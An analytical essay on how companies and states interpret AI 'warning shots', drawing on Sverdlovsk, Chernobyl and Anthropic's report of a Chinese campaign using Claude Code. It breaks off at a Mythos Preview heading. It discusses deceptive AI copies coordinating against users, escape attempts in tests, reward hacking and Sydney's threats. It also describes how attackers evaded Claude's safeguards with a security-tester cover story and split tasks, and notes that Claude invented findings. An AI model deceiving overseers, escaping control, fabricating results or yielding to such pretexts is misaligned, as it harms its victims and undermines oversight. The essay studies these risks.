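# How rival states and companies interpret AI warning shots

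## What an AI warning shot is and how rivals can respond to one

An AI warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger of artificial intelligence while there is still time to act on it. The phrase comes from soldiers and sailors, who fire a first shot wide of the target to make the other side stop. Writers on AI safety use it for events such as a model deceiving its users, or an agent (an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal) breaking into computers. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a recent case.

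An AI warning shot only helps if the people who learn of it treat it as a warning, and many of those people are competitors. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete for customers and staff. The United States and China compete over the technology as a whole, and American politicians compete over what to do about it. Each of them stands to gain or lose from how an incident is judged, especially when the system at fault is their own.

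An incident usually reveals one of two dangers. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. Misuse means that a person or state deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. It was misuse when intruders used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 and took large amounts of private data. It would have been misalignment if an agent had broken into the same agencies because it had worked out that this would help it finish an unrelated task. Much of the argument after an incident is about which of the two it was, because misuse puts most of the blame on the user and misalignment puts it on the developer.

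### How much harm it takes

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that changes the outlook of a substantial fraction of the governments, AI researchers and others who matter. Nobody can apply this definition on the day of the event, because its effect on people's views isn't yet known. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to start worrying when a warning shot arrives hasn't said what evidence would convince them.

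Defining the term by the event itself avoids this problem, but people disagree about how bad the event has to be. Some writers on existential risk reserve "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes people take later ones more seriously, and call anything smaller a "warning sign". Most people use the term more loosely, but they disagree about how loosely, and one online exchange shows the range of views.

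In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the first very capable AI systems will probably resemble one another closely. He inferred that the world is unlikely to get a warning shot for deception. If the first such system is deceptive and its developers miss this in training, its many near-copies can coordinate, wait for a good moment and turn on their users at once. In the discussion that followed, another participant compared this to a mutiny. A sensible mutineer waits until the crew is strong enough to win, so the captain gets no small mutinies to learn from.

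A critic thought this far too pessimistic, and the two sides took a long time to notice that they defined "warning shot" differently. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm caused by a deployed model, which excludes a laboratory test that turns up deception. The critic also counted laboratory findings, even faults that a developer catches during training, as long as they could bring experts to a consensus. A third participant used a stricter definition that required a death or the loss of millions of dollars, arguing that evidence of danger would be plentiful anyway and that a warning shot is meant to alarm people whom evidence doesn't move.

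They tested their definitions on an old experiment in which a system trained to play a boat-racing game with a badly chosen reward pursued the reward and neglected the race. The critic called this a minor warning shot. The participant with the strict definition called it evidence that had alerted hardly anyone. Specialists in reinforcement learning had found its lesson too obvious to need a demonstration.

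The critic then estimated probabilities under the wider definition, assuming that progress comes without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. They were 95% for incidents that cause slight damage and some loss of trust; 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as an AI embezzling money; 60% for major damage that would be huge news; and 20% for an AI that tries to take over the world and fails. These are one person's guesses, but they explain how one researcher could take warning shots almost for granted while another expected none for deception.

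The wider definition is more useful for studying rivals, since they argue over test results as readily as over real damage. But it also covers incidents that do little or no harm, and these are easier to dismiss. *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* gives the example of "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened to kill users or report them to the police. It could do neither, so the threats became a running joke, and Microsoft patched the chatbot. Gwern argues that early failures will nearly always look clumsy, a bit adorable, and easy to dismiss as bugs.

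California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act both require developers to assess the risk of losing control of an AI system, but experts still define "loss of control" in quite different ways. A loose definition makes false alarms more likely, and after a few of them, people can more easily ignore a real one.

### What has to go right

Advocates of a halt to frontier AI development have proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. It must be likely to happen, and happen early enough for people to prevent something worse. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible, and it must produce a backlash against AI development. Finally, a worked-out and legitimate policy response must be available, with well-placed people ready to push for it. The backlash condition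 reflects the goal of a halt, and somebody who wanted better defences without one would drop or at least soften it. The list is still a good checklist for understanding why alarming events so often lead to no effective action.

In 2015, a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but left little impression outside the security profession. A 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, was visceral because it disrupted ordinary life. Criminals locked the company's billing systems. They damaged nothing physical and never touched the pipeline's controls, but the operator suspended the flow, drivers queued and panic-bought fuel, and the White House stepped in.

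Suddenness is rarer. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. Twenty years ago this would have seemed like science fiction, but people had got used to each step before the next one came, and the press covered such robotic assaults as defence-industry news. IST's *Q&A*, an interview with three authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, similarly describes losing control of AI as a slow build-up and then a rush at the end, with no clear signal to mark the start. Experts have predicted AI-assisted cyberattacks for so many years that one more will surprise nobody unless the damage, or the AI's part in it, far exceeds what people expected.

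Rivalry has little effect on how strongly people feel an incident. A fuel shortage, for example, is just as visceral whoever caused it. Rivalry starts to matter when people ask what caused the incident, whom to be angry with and what to do.

Attribution is the judgement of whether an AI system, its developer, a human user or a foreign state caused an incident. Each party would prefer to blame a particular culprit, and the facts are often unclear enough to let it. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, for example, and investigators had not confirmed what part, if any, AI played in it. A pandemic would be harder to attribute. Scientists still argue over the origin of COVID-19, and an engineered pathogen might carry no trace of the AI that helped to design it. The best evidence would be the developer's records of what users asked its model. The developer may not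 have kept those records, and if it did, it may not want to hand them over, since it may have the most to lose from an answer.

Even a developer that wants to know what went wrong may be unable to find out. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood their machine well enough to trace the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation, near a leaky coolant line. When an AI model does something that nobody asked for, its developer mostly retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, and nobody identifies a comparably specific cause. A crash report that names a faulty part is much harder for rivals to dispute than a statement that a model did something odd and now does it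 less often.

Backlash can also go in the wrong direction. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as a shock that gets institutions moving, but the United States responded by building rockets faster. A demonstration of what AI can do in a rival's hands is likely to have the same effect. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent, and a public that hears this will want more military AI. If a hostile state used AI to shut down a power grid, it would probably do so during a larger crisis, when nearly all of the anger would fall on the state rather than the technology.

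A government can have a policy ready and find that it binds only its own companies, in which case the rival's companies are the first to benefit. One sensible proposal, from the discussion under *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, is for everyone to agree in advance to treat a specified event as a tipping point. This would settle what an incident means before anyone knows whose system will cause it, since it is probably too late to get agreement afterwards.

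### Dismissing, contesting and weaponizing

A rival who would rather not join in a shared response has three ways to avoid one.

- To dismiss an incident is to deny that it shows a danger worth acting on. A developer whose model has tried to escape during a test might say that the scenario was contrived and the model was only playing a role.
- To contest it is to accept that something happened but dispute its cause, its meaning or the motives of whoever reports it. After an AI-assisted biological attack, developers might say that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence.
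- To weaponize it is to use the incident to damage a rival or to gain an advantage over it. Members of the American government who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq used the attacks of September 11, 2001, which terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan had organised.

All three examples come from *If Anyone Builds It*, where Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that politicians might one day use a minor AI disaster much as they did in the Iraq example, this time to pass a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), even if the AI that caused the disaster was feeble. Someone who weaponizes an incident wants people to take it very seriously, not forget it as a dismisser would, and so can look for a while like an ally of those who do take it seriously. The damage comes later, when people associate the incident with one side. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this happened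 with research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In their view, the pandemic should have made stricter rules on this research easy to pass, whatever its origin, but the politics of the question may have left such rules further off than before.

Plenty of disagreement is honest, however. The participants under Hubinger's post had no product to defend, yet they disagreed at length about nearly everything before one of them realized they had been using different standards, said so, and moved toward the other's view. Somebody who doubts that AI played a part in the Minnesota attack may be waiting for the investigators' findings.

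To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether the speaker would read the same facts the same way if the system belonged to a rival. A company that calls a sabotage test artificial when its own model fails, but cites the same kind of test when a competitor's model fails, is judging the result by whose model it is. A sceptic who dismisses both results passes this check, as does a pessimist who finds both alarming, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

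The test has limits. It needs either two roughly similar incidents, which are rare, or a standard that the speaker announced beforehand. A developer also knows more about its own system than about anyone else's, so it can have good reasons for judging the two differently, and outsiders can then ask it to show them what it knows. The test also can't distinguish lying from self-deception. *If Anyone Builds It* says developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds", and someone who had done that would fail the test without lying. Most importantly, a biased speaker may still be right about what happened, so failing the test is only a reason to look for better evidence than the speaker's word.

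### Two expectations

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that, because of those incentives, experts will never agree on what any single observation means, since too many of them work for companies that need it to mean little. They also expect people to get used to warnings, so that the first escape attempt in a laboratory is news but a slightly better one the following year is not. They think a disaster big enough to overcome this would almost have to come from a fairly stupid AI, since a superintelligent one would leave no survivors to learn from it. Developers could then say that the solution is smarter AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think a warning shot might still help, but only where people in government were already worried and prepared.

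There is some evidence for this pessimism. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study of how far sceptics about AI risk would move after a series of warning shots that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Their estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.25%, which is two and a half times as high but still a strikingly small change for a disaster on that scale. People predict their own reactions badly, though, and a real disaster might well shake them more than an imagined one did.

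Others expect concern to grow without any catastrophe. They think the public and politicians have not been paying attention to the danger, which is easier to fix than indifference. Concern among people who follow AI has grown for fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Incidents that hurt nobody, public statements by scientists and job losses can all add to it. Those who hold this view also think comparisons with nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks are misleading. Politicians could wait for those to happen before acting because their own lives were seldom at stake, whereas an AI that escapes control threatens the powerful along with everyone else. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before they had seen one explode.

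One objection to the hopeful view is that most people form their beliefs by feeling, and even a good argument about the future rarely produces that feeling. The objection has some force, but it applies less to the few hundred officials and executives whose decisions matter most here. The nuclear example seems a bigger difficulty. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were both concerned about nuclear weapons, as the hopeful view requires, and both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. But they could not agree on the details, and each went on to build thousands of warheads.

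A warning shot that worries only one side is unlikely to make either side hold back. Holding back a powerful AI system means giving up part of a lead, and a company or country will do that only if it believes that the system is dangerous and that its rival will hold back too. A rival that sees no danger has no reason to hold back, and it will probably suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down. Each time it presses ahead, the worried side has more reason to do the same.

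## Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl: how Cold War rivals read two Soviet accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about what had killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, they traded accusations for a few weeks, and within five months both had signed treaties on nuclear accidents. The Soviet government tried to hide both accidents, so comparing them is a fairly good test of what makes rivals accept a single account of a disaster.

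### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of Sverdlovsk. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The wind was blowing away from most of the city. He thought hundreds of thousands could have died if it had blown the other way. People began falling ill on 4 April, and at least 66 had died by the middle of May.

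Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Officials offered vaccination to 59,000 people, about 80% of whom received at least one dose, and put up posters warning against uninspected meat. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the district where most of the victims lived, which made little sense if the source was contaminated meat.

The news reached the West slowly. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace it to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which in October 1979 ran a short report of a germ accident. American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

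The accident suggested that the Soviet Union had broken its commitments under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. In the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980), American agencies judged it highly probable that the facility still ran an active biological warfare programme. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks, but dissented on current production, for which it saw too little evidence.

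The American ambassador asked for an explanation on 17 March 1980, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry answered three days later. The ministry said that anthrax had broken out naturally among animals and that people had caught the intestinal form from meat sold without veterinary supervision, according to the translation in the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department* (1980). It also attacked the Americans' motives, accusing someone of using an invented pretext to cast a shadow on the convention, which a conference in Geneva was reviewing that week. The official who delivered the reply complained that the ambassador's words had appeared in the press within 24 hours. Some Americans also disliked the handling of the affair, which Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* presented as another overreaction by the Carter administration.

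Relations were already bad after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Officials under President Reagan soon made the Sverdlovsk accusation part of a larger campaign, alongside a charge that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators eventually found the yellow rain charge unsubstantiated, which made the Sverdlovsk charge less credible too.

The Americans were right about the source of the anthrax, but they had some details wrong. Some of their estimates of the death toll ran as high as 2,000. Part of the CIA's evidence was that the Soviets had relied almost entirely on military forces to deal with the outbreak, but researchers who later went to Sverdlovsk concluded that soldiers had played little or no part in the medical response.

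### The scientists who found the Soviet account plausible

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time supporter of a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence for the CIA in 1980 and doubted it. People had kept dying for nearly two months, which seemed too long for a single cloud of spores, so the analysts supposed that spores had killed the first victims and meat from infected cattle had killed the later ones. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in their reports, so he distrusted the sources. An American professor who was working in Sverdlovsk at the time also reported seeing nothing unusual.

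In 1986 Soviet officials let Meselson question four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. In April 1988 three Soviet physicians toured the United States and presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists. *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, 1988) describes that account in detail. According to the physicians, livestock had eaten badly sterilised bone meal from a single 29-ton lot, and private owners had slaughtered sick animals and sold the meat illegally. They reported that 96 people caught anthrax and 64 of them died.

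The physicians had explanations for facts that seemed not to fit their account. Nearly a third of the intestinal cases were workers at one ceramics factory, which they said had sold meat from an infected carcass. Only one child had fallen ill, supposedly because families saved their meat for the adult with the heaviest job. The physicians also showed photographs of damaged intestines. Meselson found this plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks, and he told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

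Meselson had reasons to doubt his own government, which kept most of its evidence secret and had been wrong about yellow rain. Source discounting, which means giving a report less weight because its author gains from being believed, is usually sensible. But the Soviet government had at least as much to gain, and outsiders could not check its story either. Meselson seems to have discounted the American account more heavily than the Soviet one. To his credit, he also kept asking to investigate in Sverdlovsk himself.

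### Mapping the victims against the wind

The admission came from Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that the Americans had been right, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted a military cause. People tend to believe an admission that is damaging to the person who makes it. Yeltsin's was only partly damaging to him, since most of the blame fell on the KGB and on a state that no longer existed. He also gave no details, and the chairman of his own disarmament committee soon expressed doubt that the facility was the source.

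Meselson was finally able to visit in June 1992, and again in August 1993. One of his six co-authors, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated the victims in intensive care and was among the Soviet doctors he had questioned in 1986. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) worked without most of the hospital records, which local officials said the KGB had confiscated. They began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, notes on 42 autopsies and interviews with relatives and friends, and identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

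For the 66 patients (by coincidence, the same number) whose home and workplace they knew, they mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April, placing most workers at their workplaces and pensioners at home. Fifty-seven of these locations were in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine patients lived in the strip, which also contained the ceramics factory.

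The date came from five reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at an army base inside it, starting on 2 April. Readings from the city's airport showed a north wind blowing along the strip for most of that day, but fewer than 2% of readings for the rest of April showed a wind from that direction. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away.

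Old experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks, which explained the late deaths without infected meat as the source. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*, Meselson called the findings "definitive proof".

Disagreement continued over the quantity of spores that had escaped. Meselson and colleagues estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, little enough that the facility might have been doing defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, still denied that the facility was responsible. He claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but five people on the government's list of the dead had lived there. He also claimed that his computer analysis favoured a plot to discredit the institute as the explanation.

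### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes the first official report to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In it, the energy ministry misled Soviet leaders by claiming that the fire was out and that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat. The leaders soon learned that the report was wrong and ordered an evacuation, but they did not tell the world about the accident.

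On 28 April, the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl, detected radioactive contamination that had not come from the plant. The Swedes traced it to the Soviet Union and asked Moscow about it. That evening Soviet television broadcast a few sentences about a damaged reactor and a government commission, according to the text published by RFE/RL.

In an account published by the Gorbachev Foundation, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained that because the world heard about Chernobyl from Swedish scientists, it got the false impression that his government was hiding something. The Politburo's papers make his denial hard to accept. In May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold. By August officials were recommending that factories make sausages with one part contaminated meat to ten parts normal meat, and distribute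 the contaminated meat as widely as possible around the country.

With so little official information, some Western media reported thousands of deaths at Chernobyl. American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet figure of two dead was preposterous, but it was correct for the first day. About 30 people died in the first few months. The Americans were wrong to discount the source in this case, because a government with a reputation for lying had given an accurate number.

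Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. In a television address that day, he called Western coverage and government statements "a mountain of lies", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Says the ‘Worst Is Over,’ Blasts West ‘Lies’*. British diplomats noticed no real hint of apology, according to a telegram summarised in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Chernobyl*. The White House replied the same day that it had made no effort to gain political capital from the tragedy, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986). However, Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the White House staff, had seen ways to "capitalize on this indirectly", though he advised against exploiting the accident too much, partly because this could drive Gorbachev into a corner.

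Both sides still left room to cooperate. The first of four proposals in Gorbachev's speech included a system for notifying other countries of reactor accidents, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Chernobyl' Update* (1986). The White House reply also called for prompt reporting. Gorbachev (1986), in *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev, General Secretary of the Central Committee*, then asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, for notification, mutual assistance and possibly a convention covering both.

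At a review meeting in Vienna in late August, Soviet experts gave foreign specialists a much franker account than most had expected. On 26 September the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to report promptly any accident whose radioactive release could endanger people in another country. The Convention on Assistance sets out how a state can ask for help.

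The Vienna account was still misleading about the cause. The IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety relied on it for its 1986 report, INSAG-1, which put most of the blame on operators who had broken the rules during a test. In 1992 the group revised this judgement in INSAG-7, which gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

Soviet leaders knew about the design flaws before Vienna. *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) records a secret meeting on 3 July at which Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, named the operators' mistakes as the main cause but also described serious faults in the reactor. When its cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, and this effect was twice as strong as the designers had projected. The control rods, which are supposed to slow the reaction, could speed it up as they began to enter the core. The reactor exploded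 about six seconds after the command to shut it down.

Shcherbina also said a new rule required operators to shut the reactor down if its power fell to 700 megawatts. The operators had run the test at about 200. His experts expected an international inspection to leave this type of reactor "ostracized".

### Why one accident led to a treaty and the other to a long dispute

The simplest explanation is that foreign instruments detected only one of the accidents. Swedish instruments picked up the fallout from Chernobyl, and Moscow broke its silence a few hours later. The spores from Sverdlovsk drifted over Soviet countryside. American satellites did show roadblocks, but these also fit the Soviet doctors' account, in which the roadblocks were there to stop uninspected meat. Since the intelligence agencies kept most of their evidence secret, everyone else had to choose which government to trust.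 The 1994 study changed that by combining wind readings from an archive in Colorado with the victims' addresses, which the researchers could get only in Sverdlovsk.

Both cases therefore support the idea that rivals come to accept the same account of an accident when each can check it without taking the other's word. But the fallout from Chernobyl only proved that a reactor had released it. Foreigners depended on Soviet testimony to learn why, and it took six years to correct that explanation. Proof of an accident doesn't produce a treaty either, and the Americans could have gone on using Chernobyl against the Soviet Union for years.

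Harm across borders better explains the treaties. Fallout from Chernobyl came down on Poland, Sweden and other countries, and their governments wanted to hear about the next accident before their own detectors found it. The notification convention fits this concern, since it covers releases that could harm another state. A similar convention for germs would not have covered Sverdlovsk, where all the known victims were Soviet. It is hard to separate the effect of harm from that of measurement, because the same fallout did the harm and set off the alarms.

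Gorbachev also gained from openness. He wanted a reputation as a reformer, and he used Chernobyl in his letter to the IAEA to argue for a ban on nuclear tests. But this was probably not the main reason for the difference, because his government still hid the truth about Sverdlovsk. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal memos showing that senior officials chose in December 1989 to keep the story of a natural outbreak. The Foreign Ministry suggested a little more openness in January 1990, but withdrew the idea after the defence minister objected that exchanging information with the Americans would contradict every previous Soviet claim. By then a leading Soviet scientist had defected and described the weapons programme to the British. The foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart that August still included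 a flat denial that the Soviet Union had biological weapons.

Military secrecy therefore seems to be the main reason the Soviet side took so long to admit the truth about Sverdlovsk. Doing so meant confessing to a large, illegal weapons programme that was still active, while honesty about Chernobyl meant admitting that a civilian power station was badly run and, eventually, that it was badly designed.

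Two accidents can't establish how much each factor matters, and these two differed in other ways. States could build on the IAEA's existing guidelines on sharing information, while the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The nuclear conventions also required little of states, which had to report accidents and organise help but didn't have to close reactors or give up a lead over rivals.

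### How far the comparison holds for AI

On most of these counts, an AI incident looks more like Sverdlovsk. The developer usually holds the logs of what its model did, so if a model deceives the people testing it, outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to publish. The KGB had to confiscate hospital records, but a developer can keep an incident quiet by saying nothing, because nobody else had the evidence.

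An AI incident produces nothing like fallout that a neighbouring country's instruments could pick up. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but neither has a detector that would reliably reveal an incident the other chose not to report.

AI is also the technology that rivals are racing to build. The United States did not want to copy the Chernobyl reactor, so the Soviet experts in Vienna revealed little of value when they explained how it had failed. A company that explains how its model escaped from a test also tells competitors what the model can do, and a government that plans to use the model in war may want to keep the incident secret.

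Outsiders can investigate some AI incidents more easily than they could the Sverdlovsk accident. They can test any model that a developer has released, but they had no such access to Compound 19. An AI agent that breaks into the computers of a company in a rival country may also leave login records, altered files and copies of its own code there. The company can study and publish this evidence without asking the developer, as Sweden could with its radiation readings after Chernobyl.

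This is a good reply for break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face, which are among the incidents most likely to alarm people outside the industry. But a victim can prove a break-in more easily than it can prove who or what was responsible, as the Minnesota water attack showed. A competent intruder can delete records or imitate someone else.

Even when the victim can trace an agent to a particular company, it usually can't tell whether a person ordered the attack. The victim would need the developer's logs to tell misuse from misalignment. An incident that never leaves the developer's network gives outsiders no traces, and some of the earliest warnings are likely to be of this kind.

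## Two warnings from Anthropic: a Chinese espionage campaign and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, issued two warnings about AI and hacking between November 2025 and April 2026. Both times, the evidence concerned its own product and the company held most of it. This let critics reply that Anthropic was advertising, and several did so before anyone outside the company had checked the facts.

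### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It breached a handful of them, or four according to Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on*. Retellings soon raised the number, and CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* said the group had breached at least 30.

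The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The hackers chose the targets and approved the major steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, tested them and sorted the stolen data. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

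Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of the requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This estimate seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that people had built the software that gave Claude its tasks, and that this was the hardest part of the system. He thought the same campaign would normally have taken a team of about ten people, but he did not call it fully automatic. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including logins that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

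The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) pointed out that the report didn't explain why Anthropic blamed China. Klein later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets would probably interest China's Ministry of State Security. He added that the hackers mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose everything, so outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the rest.

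### The critics

The best-known critic was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had responded to the report by calling for AI regulation. LeCun told him he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He said Anthropic was using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Meta had released many such models, so it had an interest in the matter too.

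A month before the report, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) recorded the same accusation from David Sacks, who was then in charge of AI policy at the White House. The accusation doesn't fit the report very well, because Anthropic asked for stronger safeguards, more sharing of information about attacks, and more use of AI by defenders, but didn't ask for a law or mention open models. Still, a company can frighten politicians into regulating without asking them to, and Murphy's reaction shows how that might work.

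Others thought Anthropic was after customers. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who wrote, "This Anthropic thing is a marketing stunt." Anthropic's report does end by recommending Claude for defence, but a pure advertisement would probably have left out that Claude fell for a cover story and made things up.

The more useful criticism was about evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have been in their systems. A specialist who writes as djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" because so little of it could be verified, according to The Stack. Other companies had published such details, including the security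 firm Volexity, which did so in October for another group that it linked to China and believed was using AI.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with technology firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

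It seemed odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer could watch them, and this led to two opposite theories. The researcher known as The Grugq took it as a reason for doubt, asking why China needed Anthropic if it was doing so well in the AI race. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that the hackers must have wanted Washington to see them. But the hackers may simply have preferred Claude Code to the alternatives and accepted the risk of being watched.

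### A Chinese culprit

The day after the report appeared, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. The spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the details, called the accusation groundless, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*, 2025). The Soviet Foreign Ministry had similarly attacked the motives behind the American question about Sverdlovsk. The reporter had asked about Chinese hackers, and Lin defended China without mentioning AI. Neither of them raised the possibility that somebody might use the same methods on Chinese companies.

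In Washington, Murphy was unusual in blaming the technology. He wrote that it would "destroy us" sooner than people thought unless Americans made regulating it a national priority. The House Homeland Security Committee focused more on China. Its *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) announced a hearing, and the full title describes the campaign as a "PRC [People's Republic of China] Cyber Operation".

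CyberScoop reported that the committee's letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify commended the company for disclosing the spying campaign, although its product had done most of the work. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, appeared at the hearing on 17 December, which also covered quantum computing and the cloud. Andy Ogles, a Republican who chairs one of the two subcommittees involved, told the hearing that "if we don't get this right, we’re screwed". IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing* reports that he asked people to forget party politics because the matter was one of national security.

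Blaming China was reasonable if Anthropic had identified the hackers correctly. The hackers had lied to Claude, and Anthropic had banned their accounts, warned victims and told the authorities. But blaming China also made a new kind of incident look familiar. China has spied on American companies for years, and the usual response is to improve defences. The newer problem was that an agent could carry out most of an attack before its developer noticed, and that would be a problem wherever the hackers came from.

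China also seemed likely to gain the most. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argued that tools like these suit hackers who would rather break into everything than stay hidden, and that Western governments would probably stick to slower, quieter methods. Anyone who accepts this argument has reason to worry about AI in hacking, but that worry leads more easily to competition with China than to restraint at home.

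Anthropic encouraged the defensive response. In its report, it asked why anyone should keep developing models that people can misuse on this scale. It answered that the abilities that helped the hackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the data. This argument has some merit. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, hackers could switch to another model, and defenders would have one fewer tool.

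However, the same argument would justify releasing almost any model, because a better tool for attackers is nearly always a better tool for defenders. Whether a release is justified depends on which side gains more, and the report included no estimate of that. A developer that reasons this way can treat every case of misuse as a reason to sell more AI.

### Mythos Preview

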